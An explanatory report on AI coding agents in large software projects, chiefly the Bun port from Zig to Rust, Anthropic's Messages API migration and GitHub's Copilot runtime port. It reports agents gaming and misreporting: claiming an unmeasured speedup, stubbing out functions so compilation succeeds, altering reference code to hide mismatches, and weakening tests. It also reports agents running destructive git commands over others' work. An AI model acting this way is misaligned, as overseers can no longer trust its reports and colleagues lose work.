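Microsoft warns that the two rates aren't directly comparable, because engineers gave the agent narrower tasks and kept those that needed more judgement. The agent succeeded most often at removing old code (84.7%) and writing tests (75.6%), and less often at bug fixes (69.4%), new features (64.5%) and performance improvements (54.5%). It could write a complicated optimisation when told exactly what to do, but it also claimed that code was twice as fast without measuring it. It struggled with C++ and with Windows code, which it couldn't run on its Linux machine.

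The success rate fell from 80% for changes of up to ten lines to 64% for those of 101–500 lines, then rose to 72% for those above 1,000 lines. Toub attributes the rise to the largest changes often being mechanical and carefully specified. One failure was a request to use a Windows cryptography library for an internal function. The maintainers closed the request after more than 20 commits, and Toub concluded that the agent was poor at problems that require choosing a design.

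A closed change wasn't necessarily the agent's fault. Toub had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the 253 closed changes by cause. It classified 112 as drafts that had expired or been abandoned, mostly because nobody reviewed them within 30 days, and only 41 as having taken a wrong approach. Another 20 were useful experiments, and maintainers decided against the design of 20 more.

The agent's success rate depends on how much human help is allowed. Maintainers merged 535 changes, or 68% of all decided changes, but people had added their own commits to 280 of them. The other 255, or 32% of decided changes, contained no human commits, though reviewers had asked the agent to revise many of them. Maintainers accepted the agent's first version unchanged in 158 cases, or 20%.

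Preparation also affected the results. At first a firewall stopped the agent from downloading packages it needed, so it submitted code it couldn't build or test. The success rate rose from 38.1% before Microsoft's first changes to the setup to 69% afterwards. Microsoft attributes the improvement mainly to this preparation, though the early sample was small and newer models arrived during the later months. Even those newer models are older than the ones now in use.

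The work also shifted to the reviewers. During a flight in January 2026, Toub started nine changes from a phone, which created an estimated five to nine hours of careful review for the team.

### What passing tests leave out

Hidden tests mostly check how a program behaves, but its maintainers also have to change it later. Two of Lin's SQLite rebuilds passed every test, but one had more than six times as much code for maintainers to read as the other.

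In dotnet/runtime, the agent often exposed internal functions so that its tests could reach them. The tests passed, but other code could then come to depend on those functions, making them harder to change. Microsoft made this less common by adding an instruction against it. The agent also wrote some tests that recorded existing faults as correct behaviour, so a later repair would make the test fail and look as if it had broken something. Test code made up 65.7% of the lines in the agent's merged changes, so reviewers had to check the tests as well as the program.

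Maintainers later reversed three of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%), compared with 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). This is reassuring about serious breakages, but people seldom reverse a change because it is awkward to maintain. To measure how hard code is to maintain, a benchmark would have to repeatedly give an agent its own code back with new requirements, and record whether each change took more work or broke more than the one before. Chauhan and colleagues graded only the first finished build.

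METR found that agents performed substantially worse under a fuller judgement of their work than under automatic grading. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that its researchers give to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

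On those figures, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's internal work was probably below three hours, while the best models at the time had a horizon of about a working week on METR's tests. Some of the difference may come from how people estimate time. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a job they would finish in two hours might take one of METR's contractors much longer. The rest is probably because OpenAI's internal tasks have vaguer instructions and results that are harder to check.

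The gap looks even larger at 80% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from the models' scores on a general index of ability, so errors in that conversion could explain some of the difference.

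A model's success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Newer models still have this problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

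## Converting one large program to another language

Translating an existing program suits coding agents better than most long jobs do. The old code defines what the new code should do, and a compiler and a test suite can find many mistakes without anyone reading the new code. The best-documented case is Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 64 agents at a time to translate Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days.

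Most of the details come from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The port used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic later published a six-step migration guide based on this port and another by its employee Mike Krieger. Both accounts therefore come from people describing their employer's product, though Bun's code and history are public and outsiders have examined them.

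Bun consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Zig, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, while JavaScript releases it automatically. Bun has to combine the two approaches, and its team kept finding crashes and memory leaks where they meet. The team already ran every change through a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. Sumner wanted a compiler that, like Rust's, would reject many of those errors before the program ran.

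### Literal or redesigned, all at once or in pieces

A literal translation keeps the old program's structure and order of steps. The resulting Rust reads like Zig, and an experienced Rust programmer wouldn't write it that way. But anyone can compare the two versions and treat every difference as a possible mistake, whereas in a redesign a difference may be a deliberate improvement. Sumner chose the literal translation, partly so that the Zig code's maintainers could maintain the Rust code too, and left most of the tidying until after the first release.

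The other choice was whether to convert Bun in pieces or all at once. Converting it in pieces would have kept the program working throughout, but required temporary code to connect the Zig and Rust parts. Sumner preferred to convert everything at once, based on his experience translating a JavaScript tool from Go to Zig by hand for the first version of Bun.

The drawback is that nothing runs until late in the project. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year, with no new features or bug fixes in the meantime. This is much less of a problem when the conversion takes 11 days, because the old program hardly changes in that time.

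Bun also had tests that could show whether the port worked. Its team had written them in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, and they run Bun from the outside, so they could check both the original and the port. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor. Many programs have tests that call internal functions, which won't exist in the new language. Anthropic's guide therefore requires a usable set of tests before the port starts. Agents sort the existing tests, rewrite those that can work from outside, and then run them on a deliberately broken program to check that they fail.

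### Writing the rules first

The first of the guide's six steps produces three documents: a rulebook for the translation, a map of which parts of the program depend on which, and a list of things with no direct equivalent in the new language.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a rulebook. The newsletter writer Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that it is 600 lines long, and he quotes some of the rules. One bans the popular Rust libraries for handling many tasks at once, because Bun has its own system for that. Another covers Zig code that breaks Rust's rules on which parts of a program may change a value at the same time. The agent may reorder a few lines and leave a note for later readers, but it mustn't switch to raw pointers, which the compiler doesn't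 check, just to get rid of the error.

The list of things with no equivalent was mostly about memory. In the C version of the greeting function, the caller's duty to free the text appeared only in a comment, and Zig code has the same problem. Rust code must make clear which part of the program owns each block of memory and how long other parts may use it. Sumner had agents read every field of every data structure, trace how the program used it and propose an answer. Two more agents looked for faults in each proposal, and the results went into a table that all later agents could consult.

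Settling this in advance matters because files share data structures. If one agent decides that a structure owns a piece of text and another decides that the structure only borrows it, both files may look right until somebody tries to combine them.

The dependency map came late. A Rust program is made up of units called crates, and two crates can't depend on each other. Bun's Zig code was effectively one unit, so any file could refer to any other. Sumner had tried to untangle these references just before the port, but not thoroughly enough.

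*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the commit history, describes a 175-line script that sorted 96 planned crates into tiers and found the circular references. An agent committed the script at about 5 p.m. California time on 4 May, after the agents had added about 758,000 lines of code, according to Sumner's hourly record. The guide probably advises drawing the map first because the remaining circular references then led to the largest repair job of the port.

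Before starting on all 1,448 Zig files, Sumner tried the rules on three. One agent translated each file, two reviewed the translation against the original and the rules, and another corrected it. Anthropic also describes a comparison in which one agent followed the rulebook, another translated the same files as a senior Rust engineer would, and a third used the differences to write new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the program. The guide recommends throwing the trial translations away, since their purpose is to improve the rules.

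### One writer, two reviewers and a fixer

The same group of four agents did most of the work that followed. An implementer wrote or changed code, two adversarial reviewers looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fixer applied their suggestions before the code went into the repository.

Each reviewer starts with an empty context and receives the change, along with an instruction to assume that the code is wrong. It does not see the implementer's reasoning, because an agent that still has the reasoning behind its solution in context is likely to accept it again.

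The reviewers caught an error in the code for closing a connection to another program. The new code gave a block of memory to a C library, which would finish closing the connection a moment later and then free the block. But the code that owned the block ended before that, so Rust freed it first. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code still compiled, because the compiler can't check what a C library will do later. The fix was to make Rust give up ownership of the block so that only the library would free it.

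At its peak the port ran 16 of these groups, or 64 agents. The first attempt to run many agents together went wrong within about two minutes because they shared one working folder. One agent ran a Git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes, another restored set-aside changes, and then one ran a command that discards uncommitted work. Each command may make sense for a programmer working alone, but here it affected every agent's files.

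Lin's teams at Cursor avoided this by giving each worker its own copy of the repository. Bun's repository was too big for 64 copies to fit on the disk, so Sumner banned these commands and let agents commit only the files they had changed. The work then went smoothly but too slowly, so Sumner divided it among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents in each.

### From translated files to a working program

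At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet. Sumner had banned the Rust compiler from this stage because it takes minutes to run, and 64 agents would have spent much of their time waiting for it. Agents following the guide mark anything they can't translate confidently and move on, since the compiler will find many of the mistakes later.

Each later stage had a different source of work:

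| Stage | Source of the to-do list | Approximate time |
|---|---|---:|
| Translation | Zig files without a Rust version | 2 days |
| Compiling | Compiler errors | 12 hours |
| Tests on Sumner's machine | Crashes and failed tests | 2 days |
| Tests on all platforms | Failed tests | 3 days |

The times are Gergely's estimates, which also allow about a day for sorting out the agents' interference with one another.

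After agents moved the code with circular references, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. In each round, a script ran the compiler once per crate and saved the errors, grouped by file. The agents then worked through the list, and none of them could run the compiler again until the next round. The rounds continued from shortly after midnight until late morning, while the team slept.

The port had its second false start here. Sumner had asked for all the crates to compile, and some agents did this by replacing the contents of functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that do nothing useful. They also began to write long comments explaining why their workarounds were acceptable. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The stubs and the long comments stopped within a few hours.

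This is a milder form of the cheating METR found when it tested agents. An empty function compiles as well as a correct one, so it counts as progress in a stage that measures progress by the number of compiler errors.

After Bun compiled, the first goal was to make it print its version number, but it crashed on startup. Agents then worked through its commands one at a time, using the record of each crash to find the cause. Once the command that runs tests worked, they could start on the test suite, about 100 files at a time.

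Some of those tests used up all of a shared machine's network connections, wrote gigabytes to disk or started around 10,000 processes. Sumner limited the memory and processing power each test could use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The last stage used the team's test servers, which cover Linux, macOS and Windows on two kinds of processor each. At first 972 test files failed. Two days later only 23 did, and on 14 May all six platforms passed in the same run. The Linux tests in that run numbered 60,624, with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the port.

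### Changing the instructions instead of the code

Sumner dealt with the stubs by changing the reviewers' instructions rather than going through the stubbed functions by hand. Anthropic makes this approach the central rule of its guide. If reviewers keep finding the same mistake in different files, someone adds a sentence to the rulebook and the agents translate the affected files again.

If a bad rule spoiled one file in 20, about 72 of Bun's files would be wrong. Correcting ten by hand would leave 62, and any file translated later could have the same fault. Adding a sentence to the rulebook and translating the files again would fix them all, and little work is lost in discarding a file that an agent wrote in a few minutes. A team of people would find it much harder to discard and repeat weeks of work.

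The guide uses a script to list the files that still need translating. It counts a file as finished if its translation exists on disk, so deleting a bad translation puts the file back on the list. The script also lets work resume after a crash.

Regenerating a file becomes less attractive as the port goes on, because it may erase repairs that other agents have made. In the compiling and testing stages, the agents mostly patched existing code. The guide still recommends changing the rule and regenerating when many tests fail for the same reason.

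Sumner wrote little of the code directly. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* counts 6,755 commits. Of these, 88 carry the time zone of Sumner's own computer, and the rest carry that of the agents' machine. The 88 included build settings, decisions about the program's structure and reversals of earlier changes. Sumner describes the main job on most of the 11 days as reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something looked wrong, which does not show up in those 88 commits.

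### The result and its regressions

The outside analysis found 710,139 lines of Zig and 982,554 of Rust, an increase of 38%. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, nearly twice Sumner's figure for the Zig code, but his figure excludes comments. Part of the new code uses Rust's `unsafe` mode, and the team has continued security reviews since the merge.

By July, Sumner had reported that the new version fixed 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig version. One of them leaked about 3 MB of memory each time a program used Bun to combine its source files. After 2,000 builds, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. An earlier attempt to fix the leak in Zig failed because, without automatic clean-up, the team couldn't be confident that the fix was right.

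The port also introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The clearest example is an assertion, a line that checks whether something the programmer believes is true. In simplified form, the original was:

```zig
assert(graph.insertStale(file) == expected_index);
```

The translation was:

```rust
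debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected_index);
```

Both lines add a file to a graph and check that it landed in the expected position. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function. The program has to work out the value in the brackets before calling the function, so it always adds the file.

Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, an instruction that the compiler expands into other code. In the debug builds that programmers use during development, it expands into the check. In the release builds that users receive, the compiler removes the whole line, including the call that adds the file, so the program runs faster.

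Bun uses this graph to update a web page in the browser when a developer edits its source code. In the release build, a file needed for pages made with React was missing from the graph, and some projects failed with an error after an edit. Anyone who tried to reproduce the fault in a debug build would have found that everything worked. The safe translation separates the two jobs:

```rust
let index = graph.insert_stale(file);
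debug_assert!(index == expected_index);
```

A reviewer comparing the first two lines could easily approve the translation, since they match almost word for word. The weak point of a literal port is that side-by-side comparison, though good at finding code that looks different, is poor at finding code that looks the same but behaves differently.

Another regression came from unfinished work. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the Zig code made room for 2,048 in each. An agent wrote 64 as a temporary value and left a comment saying that a later phase would correct it, but none did. The maximum number of names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The reviewers and the whole test suite missed the error, although a search for comments about temporary values would probably have found it.

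### What the port cost

Sumner put the model's usage before the merge at around $165,000. LLM Reference's *Claude Fable 5 on Anthropic* lists the prices when the model went on sale in June, and they reproduce the estimate:

| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncached input | 5.9 billion | $10 | $59,000 |
| Output | 690 million | $50 | $34,500 |
| Cached input | 72 billion | $1 | $72,000 |
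| Total | | | $165,500 |

Cached input is the largest cost because the harness resends the entire history after every tool request. Anthropic can store its processing of the unchanged part and charge a tenth of the normal price for reusing it. Caching covered 92% of the input. At full price, the same work would have cost $813,500.

Sumner's estimate seems to leave out Anthropic's charge for writing to the cache, which is $12.50 per million tokens for the shortest storage time. If the agents wrote all the uncached input to the cache at that price, the total would be about $180,000.

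Assuming roughly ten tokens a line, only about one in 70 of the tokens the models produced ended up in the finished program. The rest presumably went on reasoning, reviews, commands and code that the agents later replaced.

The same job would be cheaper now. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. At those prices, Bun's tokens would cost $89,200. Three quarters of the saving comes from the lower price of cached input.

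Whether $165,000 is a bargain depends on what else the port required. Gergely compares it with a year's base salary for one engineer at a mid-tier American company. At that salary, Sumner's alternative of three engineers for a year would cost about $500,000. Gergely quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who called the price "an incredible deal" because nobody on that salary could have done the work in 11 days.

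Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, objects that the $165,000 figure omits the test servers, the staff and everything after the merge. Eleven weeks after its last stable release, Bun still had not published another, and the number of open change requests from its coding agent had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Lockwood calculates that the total was approaching $800,000 if the work was still costing $10,000 a day. That daily rate is a guess, but even a much lower one would have used up a good part of the saving by then. Lockwood accepts that the Bun team never claimed to have finished the job for $165,000.

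### A redesign that took three runs

Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram and now helps to lead Anthropic's experimental products group, chose to redesign an internal tool when converting it from Python to TypeScript. Krieger wanted it in TypeScript because it would be easier to package for users. Packaging the Python version for every platform had taken about 30 minutes per release. After the conversion, packaging time for one platform fell from eight minutes to two seconds.

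In a redesign, the rulebook is a design document. Krieger would have learned little from a trial on three files, since the new files weren't meant to match the old ones line by line. Instead, Krieger had adversarial reviewers look for flaws in the design, then ran the whole migration from beginning to end. Anthropic says Krieger used the result to revise the rules and the process, discarded the code and started again. Krieger kept only the third run's output, which came to 165,000 lines.

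Python lets a function accept any object with the right features, while the new TypeScript code had to state those features explicitly. Sumner listed the equivalent problems in Zig before translating, but Krieger translated first and had agents look for the gaps afterwards. The TypeScript compiler checks a piece of code in seconds, so Krieger's agents could run it in every loop.

There was no large test suite to reuse, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both the original and the converted program and compared the results. Agents worked on every difference until all seven matched. Claude then designed a broader set of tests and ran it four nights in a row, fixing what failed. These tests found small annoyances that the seven scenarios had missed.

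In *How Anthropic Builds*, Krieger and swyx (2026) say Krieger started the port over a weekend and found it complete on Monday. The whole project probably took longer, since it included two discarded runs and four nights of tests. Even if all 27 million tokens used in the main part had been charged at Fable 5's output price, they would have cost only $1,350, though the count may leave out cached input. A redesign at that price is easy to throw away. Sumner could hardly have discarded a port of all of Bun as easily, so the trial on three files was more important.

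### A port that began with one prompt

Christopher Chedeau ported Pokemon Showdown, a Pokemon battle simulator written in JavaScript, to Rust without this preparation. He wanted a faster version for training an AI player and had never written Rust.

The project began with a simple prompt asking Claude to port the code line by line. Claude soon produced thousands of lines of Rust that compiled, but closer inspection showed that it had taken shortcuts throughout. Two files each had their own definition of a Pokemon's move, so they compiled separately but didn't work together. Claude had also simplified every function that was at all complicated. As Chedeau kept asking for more, Claude added special cases all over the program to make up for its poor structure.

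Chedeau then had Claude write a script to copy each JavaScript function into a comment beside its Rust counterpart, because Claude made mistakes when it copied the code itself. The original files were too long for the agent to read at once, so Chedeau also put each function in its own file, which improved the results considerably.

Once most of the code was in place, Claude built a program that ran the same battle in both versions with the same random numbers and reported the first difference. Over about three weeks it fixed hundreds of these differences, one every 20 minutes or so, without Chedeau's help. At the end, 80 of 2.4 million battles still had different results in the two versions. The port took four weeks and about 5,000 commits, and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust.

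Chedeau repeatedly had to correct Claude for putting off difficult tasks as long as it could, and for sometimes changing the copied JavaScript when that was the easiest way to remove a mismatch. Sumner used a newer model, so comparing the two projects doesn't show what difference a rulebook makes. But Sumner's agents also produced empty functions when their instructions allowed it, which suggests that the newer model alone hadn't solved the problem.

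### Objections to the Bun port

The best-known criticism comes from Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust Bun's tests to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed code when they hadn't caught the memory bugs that led Sumner to abandon Zig.

The 19 regressions support Kelley, because the port passed the entire test suite despite them. But a literal translation keeps many of the old bugs, so the tests had to catch only what the translation changed, which is less than they have to catch in everyday use. "Unreviewed" is also too strong, since two agents reviewed every line and Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original. However, the agents were Claude, which also wrote the code, so they may well have overlooked the same things in review that it missed in writing.

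Kelley also argues that Rust deserves little credit for making Bun smaller and faster. Sumner's figures largely support him on size. The program shrank by 18 MB on both Linux and Windows, but the port accounted for only 6.8 MB on Linux and 3.8 MB on Windows. The rest came from better linking, the step that joins the compiled parts, and from trimming the data Bun uses to handle different languages. The team could have done much of that in Zig. Bun also became 2–5% faster, which Sumner attributes to a method of optimising the whole program at once. Kelley says Zig had always supported that method.

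*The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a developer's reply written with help from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, defends the port as careful engineering and argues that Rust's automatic clean-up is a real advantage in a program of this size. But it agrees that the gains in size and speed have mixed causes. It also points out that a thorough reorganisation of the Zig code might have prevented many of the same bugs, and that nobody knows whether this would have been cheaper than the port. Sumner had considered stricter rules for the Zig code, but rejected them because they would be awkward to use and the compiler couldn't enforce them.

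Kelley's question about compilation speed is harder to answer because Sumner gives no build times for Bun in Rust. A full check was so slow that it was banned from the translation stage. Kelley can build the Zig compiler, which is about as long as Bun was before the port, from scratch in 16 seconds and rebuild it after an edit in 90 milliseconds. Any slowdown in builds will delay programmers and agents every day, long after the 11-day port.

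Users also grew impatient for a stable release. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists the release dates that Sumner announced and missed, beginning with 7 July, and counts more than 5,000 open change requests. Meanwhile, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had been using the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the unreleased version's number inside a copy of Claude Code.

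The stable version, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The port can't account for all of that time, because *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) also lists many new features and fixes for over 2,900 issues since version 1.3.

Some critics accept that the port works but think it was an easy case, because the agents always had the old program to compare with. Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), replies that this undersells the result, since people can build ways to check other kinds of software too. By August, most of Bun's changes came from agents prompting other agents. Bun's next port, released in October, also relied on having an existing program to compare with. It is a type checker for TypeScript, a tool that finds certain mistakes before a program runs. According to Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, it is a port of TypeScript's own checker, which Microsoft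 wrote in Go, and it passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests.

Few business programs have tests that thorough. When swyx asked whether the method would work for a product like Instagram, Krieger said he didn't know whether that would be easier or harder than porting Bun, and suggested relying more on data from real use.

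## Proving that the new code behaves like the old

A port reaches parity when the new code gives the same results as the old, but tests can show this only for the cases somebody thought to check. Suppose a shop moves its invoicing program from Python to Rust. The tests check that the program rounds 2.4 pence to 2, 2.6 to 3 and 3.5 to 4, and both versions pass. But when a number lies exactly halfway between two whole numbers, Python's `round` function rounds to the even one, so 2.5 becomes 2. Rust's `round` rounds halves away from zero, so 2.5 becomes 3. Some invoices would go up by a penny without any test failing.

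A customer's accounting software may depend on Python's way of rounding, even if nobody at the shop ever chose it. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this as a general problem with live systems, whose users often rely on edge cases and quirks that the tests don't cover. Anthropic contrasts such systems with Sudoku, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Now that agents write the code, a live system can be easier to write than to check.

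Some of what has to stay the same is outside the code. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) recalls moving DasBlog, a blogging program of about 40,000 lines, to a newer web framework. Users needed to log in with their existing passwords, and old web addresses still had to lead to the right pages. A test suite that starts with an empty database and a new user would check neither.

### From inherited tests to formal proof

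The easiest check is to run the old program's existing tests. They predate the migration, so they don't reflect the translator's misunderstandings. Unlike Bun's, many test suites also need translating, which can weaken them. It can also be hard to locate the fault from a failed test. *ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system whose tests each ran 27 functions on average, so one faulty function could prevent many others from being checked.

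Agents can generate more tests cheaply. But if the same agent also writes the code, the tests may share its misunderstandings, and the agent can relax a failing test instead of fixing the code. Ibrahimzada and colleagues cite rates of 21.8% to 33.0% on SWE-bench for code that passes generated tests but fails the official ones.

A team can test a port without writing down the right answers by giving the old and new programs the same inputs and treating every difference in output as a possible fault. Chedeau did this for the Pokemon simulator with randomly generated battles. Recorded requests from customers are better for a business program because they include uses nobody imagined, such as an invoice that comes to exactly 2.5 pence, but the team then has to store data that may be private. Both versions also need the same clock, random numbers and database contents, or their outputs will differ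 for reasons unrelated to the port.

Recordings go out of date, so a team can also run both versions on live traffic, which engineers call shadowing. The old version answers the customer while the new one processes a copy of the request, and a program compares the results. Shadowing takes extra computing power, and the new version mustn't repeat any action that has an effect outside the program, such as charging the customer's card.

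In a gradual rollout, the new version starts serving a small share of real customers, and the team can switch them back if something goes wrong. This is the first real test of the actions that shadowing had to leave out, and the first time a mistake can harm customers. The team no longer has a second answer to compare with, so it sees only differences that cause errors, slow the service down or make someone complain, and the extra penny on an invoice might go unnoticed for months.

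A formal proof would show that the old and new code agree on every input. For a function that takes one 32-bit number, a computer can try all 4.3 billion possibilities. Two 64-bit numbers have more than 10³⁸ combinations, so somebody has to prove mathematically that both versions agree, usually with software that checks each step. No general method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. The person writing the proof also has to state what counts as the same result, including whether error messages and running times must match. Proof is therefore most practical for small, critical pieces of code, and a large service will still contain plenty of unproved code.

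### What a million matching requests establish

Suppose a team compares *n* randomly chosen requests and finds no mismatch. If the true share of mismatches is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

Even after a million matching requests, the true mismatch rate could therefore be as high as about 3 per million. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, that could mean 3,000 differing replies a day. Even if the new code is perfect, the team would have to compare three billion requests without finding a mismatch to lower that limit to one a day.

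Chedeau's simulator showed mismatches in 80 of 2.4 million battles, or about 33 per million. That rate hardly matters for training a game-playing AI, but in a payment system with a billion transactions a day, it would produce about 33,000 discrepancies daily.

The calculation also assumes that the requests are a random sample of everything customers will send. A week of traffic in March won't include the report that a customer's program requests once a year in December. Mismatches also aren't spread evenly among customers. If all 3,000 differing replies go to one company that uses an unusual feature, its program may not work at all, even though 99.9997% of replies match. Sampling rare features more heavily helps only with the features the team knows about.

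### Anthropic's Messages API

Customers' programs use the Messages API to send text to Claude and receive its replies. Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, use it too. The API's traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, and Anthropic moved it from Python to Rust to reduce the processor time each request needs.

The Japanese news report *米アンソロピック、Claude APIをRustへ全面移行 CPU7割減、初版はClaudeが書く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the project from its start. Anthropic built the API in 2023, when it did little more than forward requests. By late 2025 it also had to check each request, convert it into a form the model could read, divide it into tokens and run safety classifiers on it. Anthropic first rewrote only the part that interprets the model's output. This cut processor use by 8–10%, but data had to cross between Python and Rust three times for every token, and Anthropic decided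 the saving wasn't worth the complexity.

Claude then took about a week to write a first Rust version of the API's core. In April 2026 the Rust version passed about 98% of some 700 integration tests, which check how the parts of a program work together. But on live traffic, the text it prepared for the model matched the Python version's text only about a quarter of the time.

The tests had been misleading partly because they depended on details of the Python code and so had to change along with it. A later inspection found more than 100 places where the ported tests were less strict than the originals. The suite also covered only a tiny part of what customers could ask for. Twenty on/off features have 1,048,576 combinations, and testing them all at one second each would take 12 days for a single model.

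One of the differences concerned emoji and certain other characters. Python replaced them with character codes, while Rust wrote them as they were:

```text
Python: \ud83d\ude00
Rust:   😀
```

In most programs, a mistake in the input soon causes an error. Claude accepts almost any text, so slightly different text here would cause no error for the customer to report, though it might change Claude's answer.

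Anthropic turned to shadowing, but ran the model only once for each request because Claude can give different replies to identical requests. Comparing replies from two separate runs would have produced mismatches even if the port were perfect. Instead, Anthropic compared the text that each version had prepared for the model, then gave the model's output to both versions and compared what they did with it. Running the model once also avoided charging customers twice or counting a request twice towards their usage limits.

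Anthropic says it didn't read the customers' requests or Claude's replies. The logs recorded only the stage at which the versions diverged, the position in the text and the length of the difference. This was enough to sort the mismatches, because the same bug tends to produce the same pattern across many requests. In the example above, the Python text is eight bytes longer than the Rust text for every emoji.

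Every 10 to 30 minutes, a program grouped the new mismatches and alerted a coordinating Claude agent only if it found a new kind. The coordinator assigned each new kind to another agent and opened a company chat thread where engineers could follow the work. The second agent guessed at the cause and wrote a request that reproduced the mismatch, since the logs didn't contain the customer's original. It then changed the Rust code until both versions agreed. Comparing the prepared texts took less than a second because it didn't involve running the model. After an engineer approved the repair, Anthropic ran it in the live comparison to see whether the traces disappeared.

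The engineers also rejected fixes that would have passed the comparison. In mid-May, the Rust version was omitting the web search tool's description from its instructions to the model. Claude proposed copying the description into a file, which made the outputs match, but the engineer rejected the change. Before release, the Rust version would have to fetch the description from the internal service that supplied it, so the file was throwaway code. The copy would also become outdated if the service changed its description.

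Anthropic kept the reasons for such rejections where later agents could read them. In June, Claude turned about 60 review comments into draft rules, which engineers edited. One rule required agents to copy Python's behaviour exactly rather than guess at it. Claude then checked the existing code against this rule and found seven more places where it had guessed. The Messages API kept gaining features for months during the port, whereas Bun's old code had hardly changed during its own. Anthropic therefore added a check that required anyone who changed the Python version to deal with the Rust version too.

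General traffic moved to Rust in September, without interrupting the service or freezing new features. Processor use per request fell by about 70%. For requests from Claude Code customers, the median wait for the first part of a reply fell by about 20%.

About five months passed between the 98% test result and the switch, compared with a week for writing the first version. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) likewise describes a week of writing followed by months of preparation. Some of that time went to finishing the program, including its connections to other services, rather than to verification. But without the live comparison, Anthropic would have had a program that passed nearly every test and usually sent the model the wrong text.

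日本時事新聞 mentions no fault that reached customers after the switch, but this is weak evidence that none did. The account comes from Anthropic, and customers would struggle to notice a small difference in the text sent to the model.

### The Copilot runtime

GitHub moved its Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust piece by piece. The runtime is the harness behind GitHub's coding agents, and it handles their sessions, tools and calls to language models. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, September 2026) describes the move, which produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub is the engineer who had spent ten months testing Copilot's agent on .NET.

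The port took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the main code. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub connected the old and new code through N-API, an interface that lets a JavaScript program call code in languages such as Rust. GitHub could move a function to Rust while the surrounding TypeScript continued to call it, and it kept releasing new versions throughout.

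This gave GitHub some of the benefits of a gradual rollout, since each piece could be put to real use before the port was finished. It also made faults easier to trace. If something that worked before the port failed after it, engineers could test the version halfway through the 128 changes, keep halving the range that contained the fault, and find the responsible change in seven steps. A port that arrives all at once, like Bun's, has no working intermediate versions to test.

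The drawback of this approach is the temporary connections, as Anthropic found when its own partial rewrite kept passing data between languages. But Anthropic later had to keep two complete versions of its API up to date for months, which GitHub avoided. Anthropic could compare the complete old and new results for every request, so its method was probably better at finding silent differences. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes another move from Python to Rust in a live system, at Microsoft.

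GitHub advertised its port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", and headlines added a price of $120,000. Jovanović, who had used the same claim in a video title, calls it true in a narrow sense in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026). Toub drove the port, and coding agents wrote most of the code. Teammates reviewed the work and built the bindings that let other programs use the new runtime. Toub, quoted by Downie, says the project was "completed primarily by a single developer" while the rest of the team continued to expand the runtime.

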